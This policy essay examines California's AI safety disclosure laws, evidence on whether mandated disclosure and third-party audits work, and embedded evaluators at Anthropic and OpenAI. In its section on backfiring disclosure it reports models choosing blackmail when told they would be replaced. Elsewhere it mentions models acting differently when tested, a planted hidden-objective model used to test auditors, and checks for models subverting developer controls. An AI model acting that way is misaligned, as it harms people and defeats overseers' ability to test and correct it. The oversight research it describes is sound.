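Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how organisations respond to vague laws. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination but gave employers little guidance on how to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace their responses. Many created equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which visibly signalled respect for the law but left managers free to hire and promote much as before. This is symbolic compliance, though Edelman did not think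 it was always cynical or empty. Staff in a new office may take its purpose seriously and push for real change.

Courts then made employers' own idea of compliance part of what the law meant. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and four co-authors, examined 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat an employer's policies and complaint procedures as evidence that it had acted fairly, often without asking whether they worked.

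California reached a similar position more directly, because its legislature built SB 53 around the framework, a kind of document that AI companies had already invented. The value of a framework now depends on how officials and judges interpret it. If they accept any plausible framework and any plausible reading of it, a developer can comply only on paper. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made two accusations against OpenAI in 2026 that gave California its first chances to show how strictly it would interpret a framework.

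### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and requires special safeguards for models that reach the High level in cybersecurity. Some of these safeguards are meant to stop the model itself from misbehaving, such as by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI put GPT-5.3-Codex at that level as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It had no definitive evidence that the model was so capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

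The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model has High cybersecurity capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model.

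The group answered that OpenAI couldn't be sure, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the framework was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading may be what the framework's drafters meant, but the company's inconsistent treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. When it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, it assumed the ability was present and added safeguards. It also admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it accepted the reassuring result of substitute tests and left out the safeguards for that risk.

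OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework and publishing a justification, as SB 53 allows. Instead, it used the system card released with the model to explain the framework's wording. The company owed a justification only if that explanation changed the text rather than clarified it. The law's good-faith exception doesn't settle the matter, because it protects a developer's statements about its compliance, not a failure to comply.

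### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

The second accusation concerned a much clearer promise. OpenAI committed in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model would receive a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require certain safeguards.

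OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards gives a tier in any category. The Midas Project counted at least three violations over the year.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The company had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and put Astra at its highest level for cybersecurity.

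This answer is stronger for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical weapons, where OpenAI can argue that its published results serve the same purpose as a tier. It has no such substitute for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. The attack on Hugging Face had exposed that danger less than two months before Astra's release.

Outsiders can't tell which duty OpenAI would have broken. If it never assigned the tiers, it didn't follow its framework. If it assigned them internally and left them out of the system cards, it followed the framework but may have failed to summarise its risk assessments at release, as SB 53 requires. The number of violations is also unclear. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if each of the three releases counts as one violation, or $12 million if each of the twelve missing tiers does.

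### What the authorities have decided

No authority appears to have ruled on either accusation as of early December 2026. In February a representative of California's Attorney General told Nolan that the office could not confirm or deny any investigation. At the end of September the office said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state laws in general, alongside its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

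The November suit against OpenAI rests on older laws, but it might still lead to a ruling that courts could draw on in later cases under SB 53. One of its claims is that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. To decide that claim, the court would have to work out what the promises meant to an ordinary reader. Until a court rules, OpenAI's own readings of its frameworks are the only ones in effect.

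### xAI and the training-data law

Another California law, AB 2013, leaves firms to decide how much detail to disclose. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI available in the state have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources, its rough volume, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. According to the law firm commentary on Mondaq, it remains unclear how much detail each item requires.

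xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. xAI argued that the state was taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and imposing requirements too vague to follow.

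Two of these arguments, on trade secrets and on vagueness, are in tension. If a developer can comply by writing that it used public web pages, licensed material and conversations with users, it reveals few secrets. The trade-secret argument is strong only if the law requires real detail, which would make the law less vague than xAI claims. A company may plead both, and doing so has a practical benefit, because even if a court rejected the suit by reading the law narrowly, the ruling would show developers how little they need to publish.

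In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

### Whether binding promises reward vague ones

SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep the promises in their frameworks vague. Suppose a developer promises to run a named test before every release and to delay the release if the model scores above a stated level. Before SB 53, breaking that promise would have caused the developer some embarrassment. Now it could also lead to a fine, an investigation and a lawsuit that quotes the promise. A careful lawyer would recommend promising to "conduct appropriate evaluations and consider the results" instead, because that promise is almost impossible to break.

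The two disputes fit this prediction, since OpenAI's critics had a stronger case when the document was more precise. In February, OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to ambiguous wording. By September, it had promised tiers from one to three in four named categories, and anyone with the framework and the system cards could see that the tiers were missing.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises in a separate, voluntary document, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's defence in September depended partly on treating the framework it wrote for regulators as secondary. A company may promise more in a document where falling short isn't illegal, but the law may then not cover the promises that matter most.

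SB 53 can't have created the vagueness in companies' frameworks, because SaferAI's low scores from 2025 show that they were vague before they were binding. The large developers' frameworks then became fuller in 2026, when they should have become emptier if legal risk discouraged detail. Customers, staff and European officials may reward detail enough to outweigh that risk. Nobody had yet paid a penalty under SB 53, though, and companies might write more cautiously after the first one.

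Defenders of flexible plans reply that precise rules would be worse. OpenAI expects to keep revising its framework as models, tests and legal requirements develop. A test set by law in 2025 might be too easy for every new model a year later, and a developer could pass it without learning anything. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's proposals for national rules, points out that much of what stricter rules would need doesn't exist yet, including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of loss of control and certified assessors.

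That is a good reason not to write tests and pass marks into a statute, but it doesn't justify a vague framework. A developer can leave the choice of test open and still promise exactly who will decide on a release, what it will publish and by what date, since none of these promises depends on new science. OpenAI's tiers were a commitment of this kind, because the company kept control of what each tier meant and had only to assign one and report it. The right to amend a framework also reduces the risk of making precise promises. A developer that finds a promise unworkable can replace it, as long as it is willing to do so publicly and explain why.

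A court could make vague wording less useful to developers by borrowing a rule from contract law, under which judges interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. SB 53 neither requires nor forbids this. Under that rule, OpenAI's admission that its wording was ambiguous would have counted against the company in the Codex dispute, and developers' lawyers would have a reason to choose clearer wording.

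## When publishing safety information changes conduct

A company's safety report can affect its business even if no court ever rules on what the report means, because customers, investors, journalists and officials may read it and react. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 rely heavily on these reactions. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, call this process an "action cycle". A company publishes information, users notice and understand it, they act on it, and the company changes what it does in response.

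Publishing safety information changes a company's conduct only if every step in between succeeds. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of publishing a useful finding. Readers then have a 50% chance of understanding it and, if they do, a 30% chance of acting on it. If they act, the company has a 50% chance of changing in response. The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. A stricter law that made publication certain would raise this only to 7.5%, whereas doubling the chance that readers act would raise it to 12%.

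Disclosure of medical errors failed at several of these steps. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it recommended that hospitals disclose serious ones. Several states required this, but Fung and colleagues judged the disclosure ineffective. Experts often needed a long investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable complication. Few people witness an error, so hospitals could easily leave it out of their reports. Patients mostly ignored hospital report cards and asked their doctors and families instead, and many had little choice of hospital.

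A company may also change its conduct before anyone reacts, because it expects readers to object. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) reports that some chemical companies cut their toxic pollution when they learned that they would have to disclose it. The paper advises governments to look for other tools when nobody agrees on how to measure a risk, when companies can't explain it clearly, or when the responsible agency can't oversee the disclosure system. The first condition largely holds for catastrophic risk from AI.

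### Letter grades in restaurant windows

The best-known example of successful disclosure comes from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving each restaurant it inspected a card showing its hygiene grade. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others took months to introduce that requirement.

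Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the grade cards were introduced. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue had not varied with hygiene before, but with the cards a restaurant earned 5% more with an A than with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. This fall was important evidence that hygiene had improved, because scores could also have risen if inspectors had become more generous.

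That last result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to more than twenty. It found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades were introduced, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994. The original method produced almost the same estimated effect when applied to nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

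The original model also wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend in the rest of California. Ho and colleagues dropped that assumption and added campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the earlier study had apparently left out. Over the longest period, the estimated fall shrank from about 30% to about 8%, too small to distinguish from chance. A modest benefit is still possible, but a 20% fall now looks unlikely.

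Jin and Leslie (2019), in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, maintain that admissions fell relative to the rest of California. They accept that the fall is insignificant when the comparison is limited to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That could have happened, but it would not explain a decline that began years before the grades.

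Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so there is still good evidence that diners noticed the grades and that restaurants earned better ones. It is less clear that kitchens became cleaner. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by New York inspectors. By the time of the reanalysis, nearly thirty jurisdictions worldwide had adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators had cited the illness result in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

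### Water customers who cannot switch supplier

American water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report on contaminants and legal violations since 1999. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers must mail it. Because most households can't choose another supplier, this rule shows what disclosure does without competition.

*The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It found that large suppliers that had to mail customers reports of their violations cut total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Those suppliers had previously averaged about one violation every two years, according to Bennear and Olmstead's *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*. Bennear and Olmstead suspected that the suppliers acted because they feared political pressure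 from customers. They doubted that the suppliers had learned anything from writing the reports, since they already had to report the same violations to the state.

A larger study casts doubt on the idea that disclosure works through pressure from customers. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, used data on more than 46,000 suppliers across the country. After disclosure, violations fell by about 33% and stayed lower for at least four years. But mailing the report to customers had no reliable extra effect over weaker methods, such as publishing it in a newspaper, and suppliers responded similarly whatever their customers' income or politics. The delivery method and the type of customer would probably both have mattered if customers' anger had driven the improvement. Baker and colleagues now think it more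 likely that suppliers improved their operations because they had to measure and report their performance, though they could not test this directly.

The national estimate has no comparison group that disclosed nothing, because all of these suppliers had to disclose in some form from the same year. It presumably rests largely on the change over time, some of which could be due to the about $1 billion a year Congress was spending on grants and cheap loans to improve water systems. Suppliers may also have taken samples at times or places that made violations less likely to show, as some had done in earlier research.

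If Baker and colleagues are right about the cause, a safety report may do some good even if nobody outside the company reads it. The benefit would be greatest at an AI developer that had never assessed its risks systematically. The leading developers were already testing their models and publishing results before SB 53, so they had less to learn from being made to do it.

### Investors and workers

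In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring mining companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), most of which have publicly traded shares, to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The companies also had to announce within four business days any "imminent danger order", which an inspector issues for an especially serious hazard. The mine-safety regulator had been posting the same violations on its website since 2000, so the law changed only where the information appeared.

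Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by these companies with other American mines. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the other mines. Output per hour worked also fell, which raised labour costs by roughly 0.9% of revenue. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends over the previous decade and had responded similarly to a 2006 safety law. Public anger after the disaster is therefore less likely to explain the difference, though the best-known companies may have faced more of it.

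Investors seem to have provided some of the pressure. A company's shares fell by 0.41% on average when it announced an imminent danger order. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, most of all funds committed to socially responsible investment. Their holdings fell more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the regulator's website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Fund managers read company filings as part of their job, but few probably checked a mine-safety database. Fung and colleagues had predicted this in 2004, arguing that disclosure works when information reaches people in the course of decisions they already make.

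Workers can be just as important. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, began issuing a press release whenever the fines from an inspection passed a cutoff of about $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in the local news. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others.

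Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that after a press release about a workplace's safety violations, violations fell by 73% at other workplaces in the same sector within about three miles. Injuries also fell. The paper estimated that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 extra inspections. A 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so it is clearer that press releases improve compliance than by how much.

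Workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Workers apparently used the publicity to demand safer conditions when they had enough bargaining power. Areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, but if fear of OSHA alone explained the improvement, workplaces elsewhere should have improved too. The Trump administration ended the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

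### What the successes have in common

In all these cases, companies had little control over how they were measured. Government inspectors graded the restaurants, cited the mines and fined the workplaces, and federal limits defined most of the water violations. The results were also easy to compare across companies. A diner can rank an A above a B without knowing anything about food safety, and a fund manager can see that one mine had more citations than another.

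Except perhaps in the case of water, the people who read the disclosures could also hurt the company. Diners could eat elsewhere, funds could sell shares and unionised workers could make demands. Fung and Kosack found a similar pattern in 16 experiments on transparency in public services and governance. They counted 11 successes, and success was more likely where people had alternatives or officials were willing to act (Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance?*).

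Transparency reports on AI models lack most of these features. The developer chooses the tests, runs many of them and writes up the results. Developers also use different scales, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels". Even an expert can't easily tell whose threshold is stricter. The scores from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute make comparison easier, but they are based mainly on what the companies choose to publish.

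### Who reads the reports on AI models

| Reader | What the reader can do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Buy from another developer | Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people |
| Investors | Sell, or press for changes | A rare disaster is hard to value |
| Insurers | Charge more or refuse cover | There are no past catastrophes to price from |
| Journalists | Publicise a finding | A strange episode makes a better story than a missing test |
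| Watchdog groups | Compare a report with the company's promises | They can't see internal records or order changes |
| Staff | Object, or report a danger to the state | Speaking up may cost them their jobs |
| Regulators | Investigate, sue and, in the EU, restrict a model | California can't demand better tests |

Watchdogs have left the clearest evidence that they read the reports. The Midas Project based its two complaints against OpenAI on documents that the company had published. The group had no power over OpenAI, but its complaints could change the company's conduct if the Attorney General takes them up.

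Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. It published a short one about three weeks later, after researchers and journalists complained. The complaints may have sped up publication, though Google had called the first release experimental and said a card would follow. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. The model stayed available throughout, so there is no sign that the critics changed the decision to release it.

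California's suit against OpenAI is the strongest case of a powerful reader acting on safety information a company published. The state opened its investigation after OpenAI disclosed its own role in the attack on Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had already detected the attack, and the disclosure was separate from the reports OpenAI publishes with new models.

Purchases and investments are harder to trace to a transparency report. A bank that rejects a model after reading its system card has no reason to announce the decision. If the bank does mention safety, it may mean leaked data or wrong answers, not mass casualties. Insurers could reward careful developers with lower premiums, but the Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. An insurer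 that excludes AI altogether gives developers no reason to be safer than their rivals.

Developers may also be changing their conduct before publication, as the chemical companies did. A company might fix a flaw to avoid having to describe it, and outsiders would see only the better result. The few visible reactions therefore don't prove that the reports have no effect. Testing this would require internal records showing what a developer found and when it decided to act.

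### How disclosure can backfire

Publicity can hurt a company that tests its own product thoroughly and publishes the results. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair when it was placed in a fictional company and told it would soon be replaced. Headlines then linked Claude with blackmail. A month later, Anthropic ran a similar test on sixteen models from several developers. In one version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail 96% of the time, the same rate as Claude Opus 4. Google had attracted no such headlines because nobody had published that result about its model. Anthropic has continued to publish unflattering findings, but a company less committed to openness might decide not to run further tests.

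An AI developer can avoid an alarming result by choosing an easier test. SB 53 allows this, because a developer has to summarise only the assessments its own framework requires. A hospital can similarly improve its published death rate by turning away the sickest patients, and Ho and colleagues cite research finding that report cards on heart surgery did more harm than good for this reason.

One remedy is to make every large developer report its results on the same few tests. A company would then be blamed less for being candid, since readers could see how its rivals had done. The tests would have to be replaced regularly, and developers might train their models to pass them, but the current system gives a company even more control over how it looks.

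Length is another problem. The system card for Claude Opus 4 ran to about 120 pages, whereas a restaurant grade fits on a card in the window. Researchers need the detail, but a customer or legislator may miss an important finding in the middle of it. Yelp tested the effect of presentation in San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on the review site reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and a prominent alert reduced them by a further 9% (*Digitizing Disclosure*). SB 53 prescribes no common format, but it could require a standard one-page summary at the front of each report.

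Readers also find it hard to interpret missing information. Under one voluntary scheme, many of the better A-grade restaurants didn't display their grades, while weaker As and stronger Bs did (*Incomplete Disclosure*). Similarly, a developer that omits an optional test from its report may have something to hide, or may think its reputation is good enough. Requiring the developer to state whether it ran the test would remove the ambiguity.

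### Groundwork for stricter rules, or a replacement for them

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* argues that SB 53 lets companies describe what they do without proving that it works, and that disclosure disciplines companies only when a law also sets and enforces standards. The essay notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure alone can't solve such problems, but it may still reduce them. Mine injuries, for example, fell by 13% after the change in financial reporting. That result also supports the essay's main point, however, because mines already had safety standards and regular inspections.

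Defenders can reply that regulators need information before they can write good standards, and that they can learn from the thresholds, tests and incidents companies disclose under SB 53. Illinois's yearly audit offers some support, because it would have been much harder to design if developers had no written frameworks.

Disclosure rules don't always improve over time. Requirements for food labels and company accounts became more demanding over the decades, but water reports had improved little in scope, quality or use, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Weil and colleagues argue that disclosure rules improve when groups form that want better information, or when companies gain an advantage from providing it. AI already has several such groups, but it is less certain that a developer gains customers by publishing a better risk assessment.

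Disclosure can also reduce the pressure on politicians to do more. It is hard to show that SB 53 had this effect, because the realistic alternative after the veto of SB 1047 may have been no law at all. The argument that disclosure replaces further regulation would be stronger if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, since states could then no longer build on disclosure as Illinois did.

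## Who runs the tests and who pays the auditor

Because developers usually choose their own tests, a law can force them to publish results without making the results informative. A developer that also runs the test can prepare the model beforehand or stop testing after a good result. Hiring an outside tester helps less than it might seem, because a tester that wants more work has a reason to please the developer that pays it.

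### How Volkswagen and Boeing passed

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the car has to pass an emissions test, which follows a published driving pattern on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Its cars passed for years this way. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess emissions by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads.

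In aviation, the manufacturer does part of the regulator's work. The Federal Aviation Administration authorises some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf, since few outsiders know the aircraft as well. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report on the aircraft (2020) that Boeing had withheld a 2012 simulator result, in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to react to the software and considered the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the agency knew about the result and did not pass it on.

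### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to pay an outside tester comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, including air and water pollution readings that an auditor takes on three visits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

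Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The other half carried on as before. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
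- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

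The researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys. In 73% of cases, the figure they reported was between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

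Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked at both groups of plants at the same time reported more honestly at the plants in the new system, so the improvement came from changing the terms of the work and not just from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, a reduction of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The back-checks had found an average of 191, and the legal limit was 30. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme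 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This was because the regulator rarely took severe action against a plant slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. An honest audit therefore raised the expected penalty for polluting mainly for the worst offenders.

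The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The parts also seem to depend on one another. Without back-checks, higher pay might only give auditors more money for the same false reports. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks.

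Roughly 30% of plants filed no audit in each year. This share did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the reform does not seem to have raised uptake. Two years may also have been too short for plants and back-checkers to start colluding. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

### What an AI regulator could copy

Central payment would be fairly easy to copy. Each large developer could pay into a common fund, and a public body would use it to pay auditors a set rate. Illinois would already have a way to collect the money because, as METR notes, it will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their disclosure statements.

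Assigning auditors would be harder because few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and some of them have ties to particular developers. A regulator might have to choose an auditor from a short list instead of picking one at random. It would also want to keep the same auditor for more than a year, since learning a developer's systems takes time. For this reason, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as financial auditing.

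Back-checks and accuracy bonuses work only when a second person can repeat the measurement. An engineer can take another sample from the same chimney, and in AI a second team can rerun a test on a stored copy of the same model or check the logs to confirm that a promised test took place. But nobody can measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. Paying two auditors to agree on that probability would encourage both to use the same conventional tests, and they could easily agree on a wrong answer.

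A regulator could instead plant a flaw and reward the auditors who found it. Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the model's weights and training data. The trial used only one model with one planted flaw, and an auditor who finds planted flaws may still miss natural ones. But planting flaws would give a regulator a way to compare auditors, and the trial suggests that access matters a great deal.

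Even copying all four parts faithfully might not change what developers do. In Gujarat, a plant could lose its electricity after a very bad reading. The American state laws impose only modest fines for a bad audit result, so an honest auditor would have less influence on an AI developer.

### Who tests AI models now

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They know their models best and can test them at every stage of training, but they also want to release them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet a release date. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) notes that a model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, whoever runs the test.

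Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Neither depends on developers for income, but they generally need a developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model, so a developer that disliked the results could decline next time.

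Developers also hire private evaluators, usually under individually negotiated contracts that outsiders rarely see. The developer can influence what the evaluator examines, when, and what it publishes, so readers often cannot tell whether a bad result was softened or withheld. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluation of new models and, for the most capable ones, further rounds at least every six months. Each developer still hires its own evaluators for this testing.

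### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, while the attack on Hugging Face was still in the news, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since started programmes, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that staff from METR, an outside evaluator, had begun working at the company. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.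 Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, needs the company's approval to publish. The consultancy Accenture is closer to an auditor under the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic pays it directly. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. If Accenture reported a serious flaw, it could risk both its fee and its wider partnership with Anthropic.

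On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

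Assessors are also limited in what they can learn from staff. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules would make it difficult for assessors to learn of a problem like the simulator result at Boeing, which employees knew about but the regulator did not.

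| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Extent of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Six staff, close to employee access | NDTV |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow | NDTV |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial tests | Still at an early stage | NDTV |
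| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls | Six staff for four months | Apollo Research |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models and tests for six weeks | Transluce |
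| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Researchers on site, working mainly for OpenAI's own staff | Mowshowitz |

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise".

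ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz, the blogger known as Zvi, thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord but not Altman's pledge. That seems right, because the accord only requires an independent auditor or evaluator, while Altman's pledge specified the access.

No outside body assigned any of these evaluators. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most direct conflict of interest. But it hopes to do a larger assessment with broader access in early 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether that happens. The prospect of continued access may influence an unpaid evaluator the way repeat business influences a paid one. METR is probably in the strongest position, since it works inside both companies and could still study one if the other ended the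 arrangement.

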